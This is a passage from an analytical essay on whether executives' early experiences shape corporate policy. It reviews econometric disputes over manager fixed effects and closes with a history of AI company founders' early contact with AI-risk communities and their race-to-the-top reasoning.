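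Law and Mills tried to narrow the possible explanations by checking whether some veterans' companies paid more tax than others'. Companies whose managers had attended a military academy, served longer or served during a major conflict did not pay more than those of other veterans. Law and Mills take this as a sign that boards' choices do not fully explain the result. But it also casts doubt on the theory that military training is the cause, since four years at an academy should instil military values more deeply than a short time as a conscript. Benmelech and Frydman's finding on length of service raises the same doubt.

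Restatements are an ambiguous measure of good conduct, because a company that never restates its accounts may have made no mistakes or may be hiding them. According to the 2014 draft, companies run by veterans were less likely to restate their accounts, which Law and Mills count as a sign of careful reporting. *Do the right thing*, a study of chief executives who had graduated from American service academies, found that their companies were more likely to restate their accounts to correct an earlier error, which the researchers treat as a sign of duty. Both readings are sensible, so a finding on restatements can count in favour of veterans whichever way it goes, and it should carry less weight than the findings on enforcement cases or option dates.

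Veterans sit on boards as well as running companies. *Military director presence on boards of directors*, from the business school Frankfurt School (2024), describes research in which outside directors with military backgrounds made boards more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company performed badly. If directors who are veterans also tend to appoint veterans as chief executives, some of the discipline that researchers attribute to the chief executive may come from the board.

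## Whether the company changes because of the person

A company led by a disaster survivor or a veteran may have lower debt only because its board already wanted that and chose an executive who fit. To rule this out, researchers need to know how the executive got the job and what the company would have done under someone else.

### What the board would have done anyway

Suppose a company's directors decide that it owes too much, and they hire a cautious chief executive from a shortlist of candidates who all promised to pay down debt. Over the next three years, leverage falls from 40% to 36%. If it would have fallen by 3 points under anyone the board would have chosen, the new chief executive's own effect is 1 point. A researcher who compares the company with itself over time would credit the new chief executive with all 4 points.

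Neither firm fixed effects nor a chance event in the boss's childhood can separate the 3 points from the 1.

Matching does not make early experience irrelevant. The directors could hire someone cautious only because such people exist, and some of them may be cautious because of what they lived through. Suppose the only available candidates had been bold ones who disliked the plan, and leverage would have fallen by just half a point under them. The supply of cautious executives then accounts for 3.5 of the 4 points, although this particular executive accounts for 1. The 1-point effect is the right answer for a researcher asking how much this boss mattered, but one asking whether the Depression still affected corporate debt in the 1980s is interested in something closer to 3.5.

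The distinction also matters to shareholders because, as Bertrand and Schoar point out, a manager who imposes a personal style may push a company into bad policies. There is no such harm when the board picks a manager whose style is right for the job.

There is some evidence that boards match chief executives to companies by their tolerance for risk. Wang (2009), in *CEO Employment History and Risk-taking in Firm Policies*, studied S&P 1500 chief executives who had changed employers often, on the theory that such people tolerate risk. Companies that were already risky or had forced out their previous chief executive were more likely to hire them. Once in charge, they raised leverage and made the company riskier still. Some of that increase may be their own doing, but a board that has just dismissed a chief executive usually wants change of some kind, so the increase may also reflect what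 the board wanted.

### Following managers from one company to the next

Bertrand and Schoar's method depends on managers who change companies, so they kept about 600 companies in which at least one top manager had also worked at another company in their data between 1969 and 1999. The manager had to have spent at least three years at each company. Of the roughly 500 managers who moved, 117 were chief executives in both jobs. Others were finance chiefs or heads of divisions.

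They first predicted each policy from the company's own average, the calendar year and conditions such as size and cash flow. Then they added a term for each manager who had moved, to see how much the prediction improved. The first three columns below show the share of the variation in each policy that the model explains, adjusted for the number of terms.

| Policy | Without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding all top managers | Carry-over to next job | Carry-over before arrival |
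|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 39% | 39% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 78% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Capital spending | 91% | 94% | 96% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| R&D | 78% | 79% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% | 0.49 | −0.02 |

The leverage results are awkward for research on chief executives' childhoods. Adding the chief executives did not improve the prediction, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. The small gain came from finance chiefs and other senior managers. Finance chiefs also had the strongest effect on interest coverage, which compares a company's profits with the interest it owes. Among all the managers, however, the differences in leverage were large. A manager at the 75th percentile was associated with 14 points more leverage than one at the 25th.

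Bertrand and Schoar interpreted these differences as personal style mainly because they seemed to persist when managers changed companies. The carry-over column shows how much of a manager's unusual policy at the first company reappeared at the second. If leverage at the first company was 10 points higher than its circumstances would predict, leverage at the second tended to be 4 points higher than predicted.

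Bertrand and Schoar also checked the timing. If boards had already begun to change direction and then hired someone to suit, the second company's policy should have started to shift before the manager came. When they treated each manager as having arrived three years early, the carry-over almost disappeared, as the last column shows. They concede that a board might wait for the new manager before changing policy, in which case this test would not detect matching.

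Other checks also gave evidence against perfect matching between managers and companies. Managers' styles had no robust relation to industry growth, and a company's departure from its industry's norm did not predict the type of manager it hired. Managers who hoarded cash or made many acquisitions also tended to run less profitable companies, which is surprising if boards always pick the style that best suits the company.

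The capital spending results fit poorly with the idea that managers change their companies. Adding managers to the model raised the explained variation by 5 percentage points, a respectable gain from a base of 91%, but almost none of a manager's unusual spending reappeared in the next job. A gain in explained variation can therefore reflect differences that do not follow managers between jobs, and the gains in the other rows need the same scrutiny.

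The three-year minimum also affects which managers are in the sample. Georgakakis, Souitaris and colleagues (2025, *Changing Ideological Regimes*) argue that a liberal chief executive who succeeds a conservative one, or the reverse, has to undo the predecessor's influence and is therefore more likely to leave early. If they are right, managers who last three years are disproportionately those who already suited the company, and the sample will miss many of those who clashed with it.

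### Departures that boards did not plan

The managers whom Bertrand and Schoar followed had all changed companies because someone wanted them to. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's policies. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), their summary of an earlier draft, describes a sample of 8,615 American companies from 1990 to 2007, with many departures caused by death, ill health and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement.

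If each executive has a personal style, a company's policies should change when one executive dies and another takes over. These changes could go in opposite directions at different companies and average out to zero, so Fee and colleagues tested whether policies varied more than usual after such departures, and found that they did not. The earlier draft of their paper reports no abnormal change in leverage, investment, asset growth or profitability. Changes were abnormally large after departures connected with the company's own situation.

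Fee and colleagues' results make very large personal styles implausible, but their test could easily have missed an effect of the size claimed for childhood disasters. Suppose changes in leverage over a few years have a standard deviation of 10 points at companies that keep their boss. If bosses differed as much as Bertrand and Schoar's 14-point gap implies, and successors were unrelated to the people they replaced, the standard deviation after a change of boss would be nearly 18 points, which would be hard to miss. The childhood effects that Bernile and colleagues estimated, of about 3 points up or down, would raise it only to about 10.5. Bernile and colleagues' own test of unplanned successions looked for change in a predicted direction, which is a better way to find a small effect, but it covered only 41 companies.

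The result is also compatible with boards choosing successors who resemble the previous boss. Bertrand and Schoar had noted that if a company's best strategy does not change, a new manager's style will continue the old one's. A board that was happy with a boss who dies suddenly will probably look for someone similar. The company's policy would then barely change, even if a different sort of person would have changed it a great deal.

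Fee and colleagues found that policy changes after endogenous departures were larger at companies that could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. The depth of the pool should not matter if any competent person could have carried out the board's plan. They infer that the new boss's style does have an effect and that the board anticipates it. Similarly, the pump maker's directors want less debt and need the right person to achieve it.

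Some executives may impose their own preferences where oversight is weak. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) studied how strongly a company's shares move with the whole market. Managers who had started work in a recession differed on this measure, and the effects were larger in smaller companies and those without an independent board, where managers have more influence. The two findings need not conflict, because a strong board can choose a manager for their style, while a weak board can fail to restrain the manager it has.

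In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos theorize that managers in complex businesses focus their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, while in simpler businesses attention evens out those differences. An average over all companies might therefore hide real effects of individual managers in the complex ones.

### Why coin tosses can look like management styles

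Fee and colleagues also object to the F-test that Bertrand and Schoar and many later researchers used. The test compares the differences between bosses with the ordinary year-to-year variation under each boss, and the result should be about 1 if bosses make no difference. But the standard version treats each year as independent, although a company's debt this year is mostly the debt it had last year. The result can therefore be above 1 even if bosses make no difference.

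A standard test can find a difference in leverage between two bosses who have no influence on it. For example, a company's leverage might start at 30% and then rise or fall by 1 point each year on the toss of a coin, with one boss in charge for the first three years and another for the next three. The five tosses give 32 equally likely histories, and in 8 of them the test finds a significant difference between the bosses. One such history is 30, 31 and 32 under the first boss, followed by 33, 34 and 35 under the second. The false positive rate is therefore 25%, when it should be 5%.

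Adding more companies makes the mistake look more certain. Across several hundred companies of this kind, the joint F-statistic would settle at about 4.75. Bertrand and Schoar reported F-statistics for chief executives of 2.0 for acquisitions and 2.5 for cash holdings.

The comparison is unfair to Bertrand and Schoar in some ways. Real leverage tends to drift back towards a normal level, so the coin tosses exaggerate the problem. Their analysis also allowed for errors to be related within each company, and they got similar results when they reduced each manager's years at a company to a single average.

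Fee and colleagues checked whether the method finds chief executive effects where none exist. According to Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, they randomly generated an artificial policy in which each year resembled the last, and the test still found significant effects of chief executives. According to the blog post *Faulty Logic?* (2023), they also kept the real data but reassigned each chief executive who had moved to a randomly chosen company in place of the one he or she had joined, and repeated this 1,000 times. The test found highly significant "styles" in these invented careers, in some cases more significant than in the real ones.

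### The dispute over scrambled careers

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's study directly. Their manager effects were generally weaker than the originals, statistically and in size. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, the effects were generally as strong as with the real careers. Carow reports that Jarosiewicz and Ross also scrambled the timing test, and that unusual policies still seemed to carry over between a manager's companies. This weakens the carry-over figures, which had been the best reason to think that managers take their styles from one company to the next.

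The scrambling test has critics too. *Faulty Logic?* simulated 100 companies whose bosses really did matter, then scrambled the bosses' careers. The estimated boss effects remained highly significant, because a boss wrongly assigned to a company's later years still picks up whatever the true boss did in them. Significance after scrambling therefore doesn't prove that the original effects were false.

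This is a weaker defense of the method than it first seems. In the same simulation, the F-statistic was 162 with the true careers and about 50 with the scrambled ones, so real effects produced a large gap between the two. Fee et al. and Jarosiewicz and Ross found little or no such gap.

Carow's simulations show when even the gap can mislead. He created 10,000 artificial data sets in which individuals affected their companies, and their effects remained significant after scrambling in 8,774. In another 10,000, companies differed but individuals had no effect, yet the test still found significant individual effects in 2,489, mostly where few people had changed employers. The share of variation attributed to individuals was more informative. It fell after scrambling in 9,064 of the 10,000 data sets in which individuals mattered.

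Carow recommends measuring how far that share falls in the real data, then comparing it with the fall in simulated data that have the same careers and a known manager effect. The comparison is sensible because a study in which few managers changed companies might show almost no fall even if managers matter a great deal. Until researchers apply the check to Bertrand and Schoar's sample, the general case for portable styles is doubtful but not refuted.

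Researchers have had a similar argument about company performance. In 2014 Markus Fitza calculated that chief executives seemed to explain about 18% of the differences in performance, but that the same method would attribute about 13% of a purely random variable to them. Quigley and Graffin replied in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* that his method greatly overstated the role of luck, and according to Carow, a different model cut the random part to 0.1%. In *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2016), Fitza maintained that most of the effect is chance. Because respected methods give estimates of the random part as far apart as 13% and 0.1%, neither figure should carry much weight.

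More recent work on debt has not settled the question of cause. Staneva (2024), in *CEO turnovers and capital structure persistence*, found that leverage changes considerably right after a new chief executive takes office and then stays fairly stable, while companies that keep the same chief executive for a long time keep their debt within a narrow range. This pattern would fit chief executives determining borrowing, but it would also fit boards replacing them whenever they want a new debt policy. Daniel Sungyeon Kim's *CEO turnover and financial policy transfer* (2025) is a later paper on the subject.

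### How investors react to recession starters

Share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on the F-test. Schoar and Zuo measured how a company's shares moved, relative to its industry, in the three days around the announcement of a new chief executive.

| New chief executive | Departing chief executive | Changes | Average share-price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession starter | Other | 413 | +1.19% |
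| Recession starter | Recession starter | 89 | −0.65% |
| Other | Recession starter | 348 | −0.67% |
| Other | Other | 1,399 | +0.10% |

Schoar and Zuo found that when a CEO who had started their career in a recession replaced one who had not, the company's shares did 1.09 percentage points better than when neither CEO had started in a recession. At a company worth $5 billion, that is about $55 million. The difference is statistically significant and remained after they adjusted for the company's recent performance, size and debt and for both CEOs' ages.

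Schoar and Zuo argue that the rise in share prices when companies announced thrifty new bosses shows that this style is both valuable and scarce. If thrifty bosses were plentiful, investors would expect any company that needed one to hire one, and the announcement would not be news. Shares rose more at companies that had been doing badly, and also at well-governed ones. Investors should already expect a good board to look for the right person, so Schoar and Zuo interpret the rise at well-governed companies as relief that the board had found that person.

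But an appointment also gives investors information about the board's intentions. If the pump maker's shareholders had doubted that the directors were serious about reducing debt, hiring a known cost-cutter would raise the share price to reflect the whole 4-point reduction, including the 3 points that any of the candidates would have achieved. This explanation fits the larger reaction at struggling companies at least as well, since a change of plan would matter most there.

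Investors did not react favorably when one recession starter replaced another, which also suggests that they were responding to a change of direction. However, this group has only 89 cases, and its result is not significantly different from that of an ordinary succession. Schoar and Zuo also consider whether companies with unpublished good news tend to hire recession starters. They think this is unlikely, because such companies would have no reason to prefer recession starters if managers' styles didn't matter.

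Investors were also forecasting, so a three-day price change cannot show whether the new chief executive went on to cut anything. It is unclear whether investors cared about the recession itself, since few would know what the economy was doing when a chief executive turned 24. They may simply have valued a reputation for thrift.

### Many possible findings and few changes of boss

Researchers have linked companies' behaviour to at least ten experiences and traits of chief executives, from living through an economic depression to holding a pilot's licence. They can test each against many outcomes. With eight outcomes, the number Benmelech and Frydman tested, ten characteristics allow 80 tests. If none of the characteristics mattered, about 4 of these tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one false finding would be 98% if the tests were independent.

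Readers can't easily correct for this because they see only some of the tests. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and a researcher who finds that a childhood event made no difference may never write the paper.

The small number of useful successions also inflates the published findings. In Malmendier and colleagues' study of veterans, the margin of error on leverage was about 4.1 points either way. If the true effect were 1 point, a study with that margin would find a significant effect only about 8 times in 100, and each significant estimate would be at least four times the true size. About one in ten of them would also have the wrong sign. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see several studies with large effects and conclude that early experience matters far more than it does.

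Bernile and colleagues' use of random birthplaces guards against a faulty method, but it doesn't show how many other childhood experiences a researcher tried first. Replication can help expose that problem, but it is slow. Jarosiewicz and Ross published their replication twenty years after the original study, when researchers in finance and accounting had already used the same method many times.

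## AI company leaders' early contact with AI-risk communities

Several people who now run AI companies had contact, years earlier, with networks of people who argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Nobody has studied these leaders the way researchers have studied chief executives who grew up near floods, and there are too few of them for statistical analysis. The evidence is a dated record of what they read, wrote, funded and joined. This record establishes exposure better than a county of birth does, because it concerns the person directly, but it is much less help with the other three links.

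### The communities, from about 2000 to 2016

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and others argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers could not stop. They debated this on small email lists such as SL4 and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that brought its members together with scientists and investors.

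The institute was better at spreading concern about AI risk than at solving the problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, said in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011) that he knew little about its research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, which he had first learned about from the institute.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was the academic branch of the AI-risk community. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the most detailed argument for AI risk. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction, and that one of them, Oren Etzioni, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

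Effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good, began with causes other than AI. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the most effective charities, many of them in global health. Some members of the movement turned to AI because they came to think that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe for everyone was worth more than a certain but smaller benefit. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, whose grants came mostly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

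In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, another new organisation Tallinn had helped to found, brought these people together with mainstream AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico. Many of the researchers signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. This was a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written soon afterwards, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure how many signatories thought the risk of losing control of advanced AI was worth researching.

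In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that overlapping AI-safety groups merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this to web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their paper comes from critics, having appeared in a journal issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the issue's editors think a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. But journalists sympathetic to the cause describe something similar. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* complains that researchers worried about AI built an intellectual world outside the universities and lost some of academia's strengths.

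The overlap matters for dating anyone's exposure, since a person could enter through a charity evaluator and end up debating superintelligence.

### What each leader did, and when

The table gives the earliest contact that has a reasonably firm date. Earlier reading or conversation may have left no trace.

| Leader | Company | Earliest dated contact | Age | Closest involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
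| Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | About 2001, reading predictions of human-level AI | About 27 | Writer, speaker |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | 2010, Singularity Summit | 34 | Speaker, seeking investors |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2013, debate with MIRI (GiveWell from 2008) | About 30 | Adviser, donor, friend |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | By 2017, when she married Karnofsky | About 30 | Donor, family |
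| Elon Musk | xAI | 2014, public warnings | 42–43 | Donor |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 2015, blog posts | 29 | Reader |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2014, dinner with Musk | 30 | Opponent |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | 2020, job at DeepMind | 28 | None on record |

Legg became involved earliest. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about human-level AI around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He soon began thinking about its dangers too. In Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, he listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests, along with cognitive bias in financial markets. The blog post *What is superintelligence?* (2016) quotes him as calling superintelligent AI "something approaching absolute power" and "the number one risk for this century". The first phrase comes from his 2008 doctoral thesis and the second from a 2011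 interview on LessWrong, when he was already running a company that aimed to build such a system. At the end of 2011 he forecast human-level AI for around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then.

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, met Legg while both were researchers in London. His contact with the communities is less well documented and mostly concerns funding, as described below in the account of DeepMind's founding. He does voice concern about AI risk today. At an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation quick enough to keep pace.

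Dario Amodei's early contact is unusually well documented. He was a physics student at Princeton when he wrote *My donation for 2009*, a guest post for GiveWell's blog. In it he said that he had given to charities in poor countries since 2006 and had found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. Most of the post explains why he gave $10,000 to a charity that delivers vaccines, and it does not mention AI. In December 2012 he took part in a group conversation that GiveWell (2012) wrote up. The other participants included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both became well known for research on AI safety.

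On 27 October 2013, Amodei joined Karnofsky and Steinhardt in a long meeting with Yudkowsky and a colleague about MIRI's strategy. MIRI's summary (2014) lists the visitors as "members of the effective altruism community". According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's choices. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is told to increase the number of smiling faces and fills the universe with them instead of happy people. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of that kind implausible. They also thought that a machine that only answers questions was fairly plausible and that looking inside it should not be too hard, while Yudkowsky expected both to be difficult. Recording Amodei only as "exposed" to MIRI's ideas would miss that he rejected several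 of them at the meeting.

Dario Amodei remained close to the AI-risk community. While he was working at the Chinese search company Baidu, Open Philanthropy listed him as a scientific adviser. He told its staff that AI's effect on the military balance between states might be among the most serious and least studied risks, and in 2025 he was publicly arguing for limits on chip exports to China. In Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he said that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems and that people can do it like any other machine learning research. So his concern was more practical than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from early on. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) places the growth of his interest in safety at Google, where he worked in 2015 and 2016, but a 2013 transcript shows that he was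 already arguing about it then.

His sister Daniela took a different route, joining OpenAI in 2018 after nearly six years at the payments company Stripe, as she says in *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. According to Karnofsky's Wikipedia biography, she married him in August 2017, and he and Dario had once shared a home. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

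Dario and Daniela Amodei both now keep their distance from the label "effective altruism". Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology" and thought it a rather outdated term. She has since compared her position to sharing some of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes both this distancing and their ties to the movement. Dario has publicly signed a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away at least 10% of his income, and all seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. The label became a liability after the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, came to light in 2022. Leaders' current statements about effective altruism are therefore weak evidence, in either direction,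 of how much it once influenced them.

Musk and Altman mostly encountered ideas about AI risk through reading, after they were already successful. In 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, and that August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. A few months later he donated to the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 he signed the institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the same year he founded xAI to train such systems.

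Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator when he wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and described a machine that "wipes us out" because it wants something else and people are in the way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, which reposts both essays, calls them among the clearest statements of the danger by anyone at an AI company. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". This suggests the communities had considerable influence, but Altman was partly teasing, as he also wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the technology he feared.

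Zuckerberg and Mensch heard the same arguments and were not persuaded. The *New York Times* later reported that in November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner with Facebook's AI researchers, who tried to talk Musk out of his fears. In 2017 Zuckerberg called doomsday predictions about AI "pretty irresponsible". Mensch spent more than two years as a researcher at DeepMind, whose co-founder had called AI the century's greatest risk, and left in 2023 to start Mistral. He told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of human-level AI was talk of creating God, and that he does not believe in God. Two people are too few for a control group, but they show that someone can hear the argument regularly without accepting it.

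### Companies that their founders built around a view

The matching problem is harder for the AI companies than for the pump maker, because the AI leaders already held their views and set up companies to act on them.

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI. Few investors took that goal seriously then, but people in AI-risk communities did. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and won his backing at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, according to an entry in the database LittleSis. Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million, the founders required it to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale.

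According to Big Technology, the sale prompted Musk to act because he worried that Google might come to control the technology. He brought a group of researchers to a dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park. Altman and Amodei both attended, but Amodei hesitated and then chose to work at Google. OpenAI started in December 2015 with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

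Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the work on its language model GPT-3, for which he had more than half of the company's computing power. He did not control when the company released models or how it presented itself, and his circle and OpenAI's leaders came to dislike each other intensely. His colleague Jack Clark recalls spending half his time trying to win over others at the company. In December 2020 the Amodeis, Clark and a few others resigned to start Anthropic, in part, according to Fortune, because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. In his account, Amodei emphasizes whether a company's leaders are honest and sincere, so personal distrust seems to have contributed along with differences in belief. Effective altruists were among the first investors. Bankman-Fried invested a reported $500 million for a 13.56% stake, though Amodei says he had seen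 enough warning signs about him to give him only non-voting shares.

The founders, early funding and many of the staff thus came from the same circles, and this is still partly true. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

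The methods researchers use to study chief executives cannot separate these influences. Firm fixed effects require companies that have changed chief executives, but Hassabis, Amodei and Musk have run DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI since each began. No sudden death or illness has forced an unplanned succession either. Even the question is odd, because if DeepMind's founders had never cared about superintelligence, the company might have been a games studio or might not have existed.

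If Altman is right about Yudkowsky's role, early contact with AI-risk communities helped create two of the three companies, which is a larger effect than 3 points of leverage. But that is an effect on who founded which companies. The founding histories cannot show whether the contact also led these leaders to run their companies differently from how someone else who founded a similar one would have.

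Founders are a small and unrepresentative share of the people who had early contact with AI-risk communities. All five men at MIRI's October 2013 meeting took the risk from AI seriously. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems, while another, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later argued that nobody should build such systems. A study that started with today's chief executives would include Amodei but omit people who drew the opposite lesson from similar conversations.

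### Comparing the contact with a flood, a draft or a first job

| Experience | What decided it | Age | What the person met with | Over by the time they led a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Chance | 5–15 | Destruction and deaths nearby | Yes |
| Depression childhood | Year of birth | Under 20 | Years of hardship | Yes |
| Starting work in a recession | Year of birth, then the choice of job | About 24 | Habits of a smaller employer | Yes |
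| Military service | A draft or a choice | Usually the early 20s | Training, sometimes combat | Yes |
| Contact with AI-risk communities | Choice | About 27–43 | Arguments, friends, funders | Often not |

The contact is least like the disasters, because all of these leaders sought out the ideas or accepted an invitation to hear them. The closest recorded case to chance is Amodei's discovery of GiveWell through a link on an economics blog, but even that was not random, because he had already spent two years trying to make his donations more effective.

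The households Malmendier and Nagel studied gave more weight to returns they had lived through than to returns they could have read about. Taken strictly, research on experience effects predicts that people will give less weight to a danger they know only from books than to one they have seen. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, so people know of that danger only through arguments.

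Amodei had an experience more like those in the chief executive studies. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, when Amodei was in his early twenties, and he switched from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years a new treatment raised the cure rate from about 50% to 95%. He told Big Technology that this is why he gets angry when people call him a "doomer", since he knows how much harm a few years' delay in science can do. Fortune (2025) reported the same interview as explaining both his urgency about AI's benefits and his warnings. The dates of the death and the change of field are firm, but his account of their meaning comes from an interview nearly twenty years later in which he was answering critics, so it deserves the same caution as elderly survivors' accounts of how hardship changed them.

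Military training is only a partial match for early contact with LessWrong. Military instructors teach norms to young adults, some of whom volunteered, and LessWrong also taught norms, such as putting numbers on one's beliefs and taking unlikely disasters seriously. But armies keep recruits in barracks for months, while a reader can stop at any time. The most informative military studies also rely on the draft, whereas participation in LessWrong was voluntary.

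Of the formative experiences studied, the first job is probably the closest to early contact with AI-risk communities. Schoar and Zuo traced much of the later management style of CEOs who started work in recessions to their first jobs. Like a first employer, the AI-risk communities could give members a shared idea of which problems mattered and people who would vouch for them, and they also supplied investors who would fund a company on that basis. The comparison fits Legg and Dario Amodei well, since both were still in training when they came across the ideas, but it hardly fits Musk, who was 43 and ran two large companies when he recommended Bostrom's book.

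The comparison with formative experiences such as recessions fails in another way, even for Legg and Amodei. An imprint has to outlast the surroundings that produced it, and Amodei, unlike someone who lived through a past recession, is still in those surroundings. A former housemate from his GiveWell days is now his brother-in-law and colleague, and many of his employees belong to the same circles. If he sounds much the same in 2026 as he did in 2013, the cause might be a lasting imprint or the people he still talks to.

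### Better us than others

Several of these founders feared AI and concluded that they should build it themselves. They reasoned that someone would develop very powerful AI whether or not worried people took part, and that the outcome would depend on how careful the developer was. They also thought a leading company could influence the others, for instance by setting an example they felt pressure to follow. In their view, careful people should therefore be in the lead, and would have to move fast to stay there.

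A calculation with invented numbers shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if a rival develops the technology first and at 6% if her own company does, and gives herself a one-in-four chance of being first. Entering the race then lowers the overall risk by 1 percentage point. If her example also leads rivals to cut their risk from 10% to 9%, the overall risk falls by another 0.75 points, because a rival wins three times out of four. The total benefit is 1.75 points. But one more competitor also leaves everybody less time to be careful. She should enter if that adds 1 point of risk, but not if it adds 3. If she is only slightly more careful than her rivals, so that her own figure is 9% instead of 6%, the total benefit drops to 1 point, and even 1 point of added risk would cancel it.

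Two people can therefore share the same fear and act in opposite ways because they disagree about the last two numbers, which no one can measure. Founders also have reasons to estimate both in their own favor. Each can believe they are the most careful, though at most one is right, and each new company adds to the pressure to move quickly. Musk helped start OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and the Amodeis left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. By 2021 there were three laboratories, up from one a decade earlier.

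OpenAI originally aimed to prevent concentrated power by sharing AI widely. In an interview quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said he wanted anyone to be able to use AI at no cost, so that it would not end up as "a single entity" vastly stronger than any person. Scott Alexander, a blogger from the LessWrong circle, replied within days of OpenAI's launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In his parable, the authorities prevent any one country from monopolising atomic weapons by posting simple instructions to every household, and the world blows up within a week. Sharing helps if the danger is a tyrant who owns the only machine, but it makes things worse if the danger is an accident that any careless builder could cause, the danger Altman had described in his own essay ten months earlier.

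Anthropic's founders planned to set an example by building leading models, adopting safe practices that would put pressure on others, and publishing most of what they learned. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a 2025 interview, Karnofsky added that a company at the front can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and find out what the strongest systems can do. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, interpreted the argument less charitably, saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called that an outrageous lie, and it does misstate the argument, which requires Anthropic to be among the leaders but not the only one. A better objection is that the founders benefit from their own reasoning, which recommends the career they wanted and has made them billionaires, at least on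 paper. Their promise to give away 80% of the money weakens that objection but doesn't remove it.

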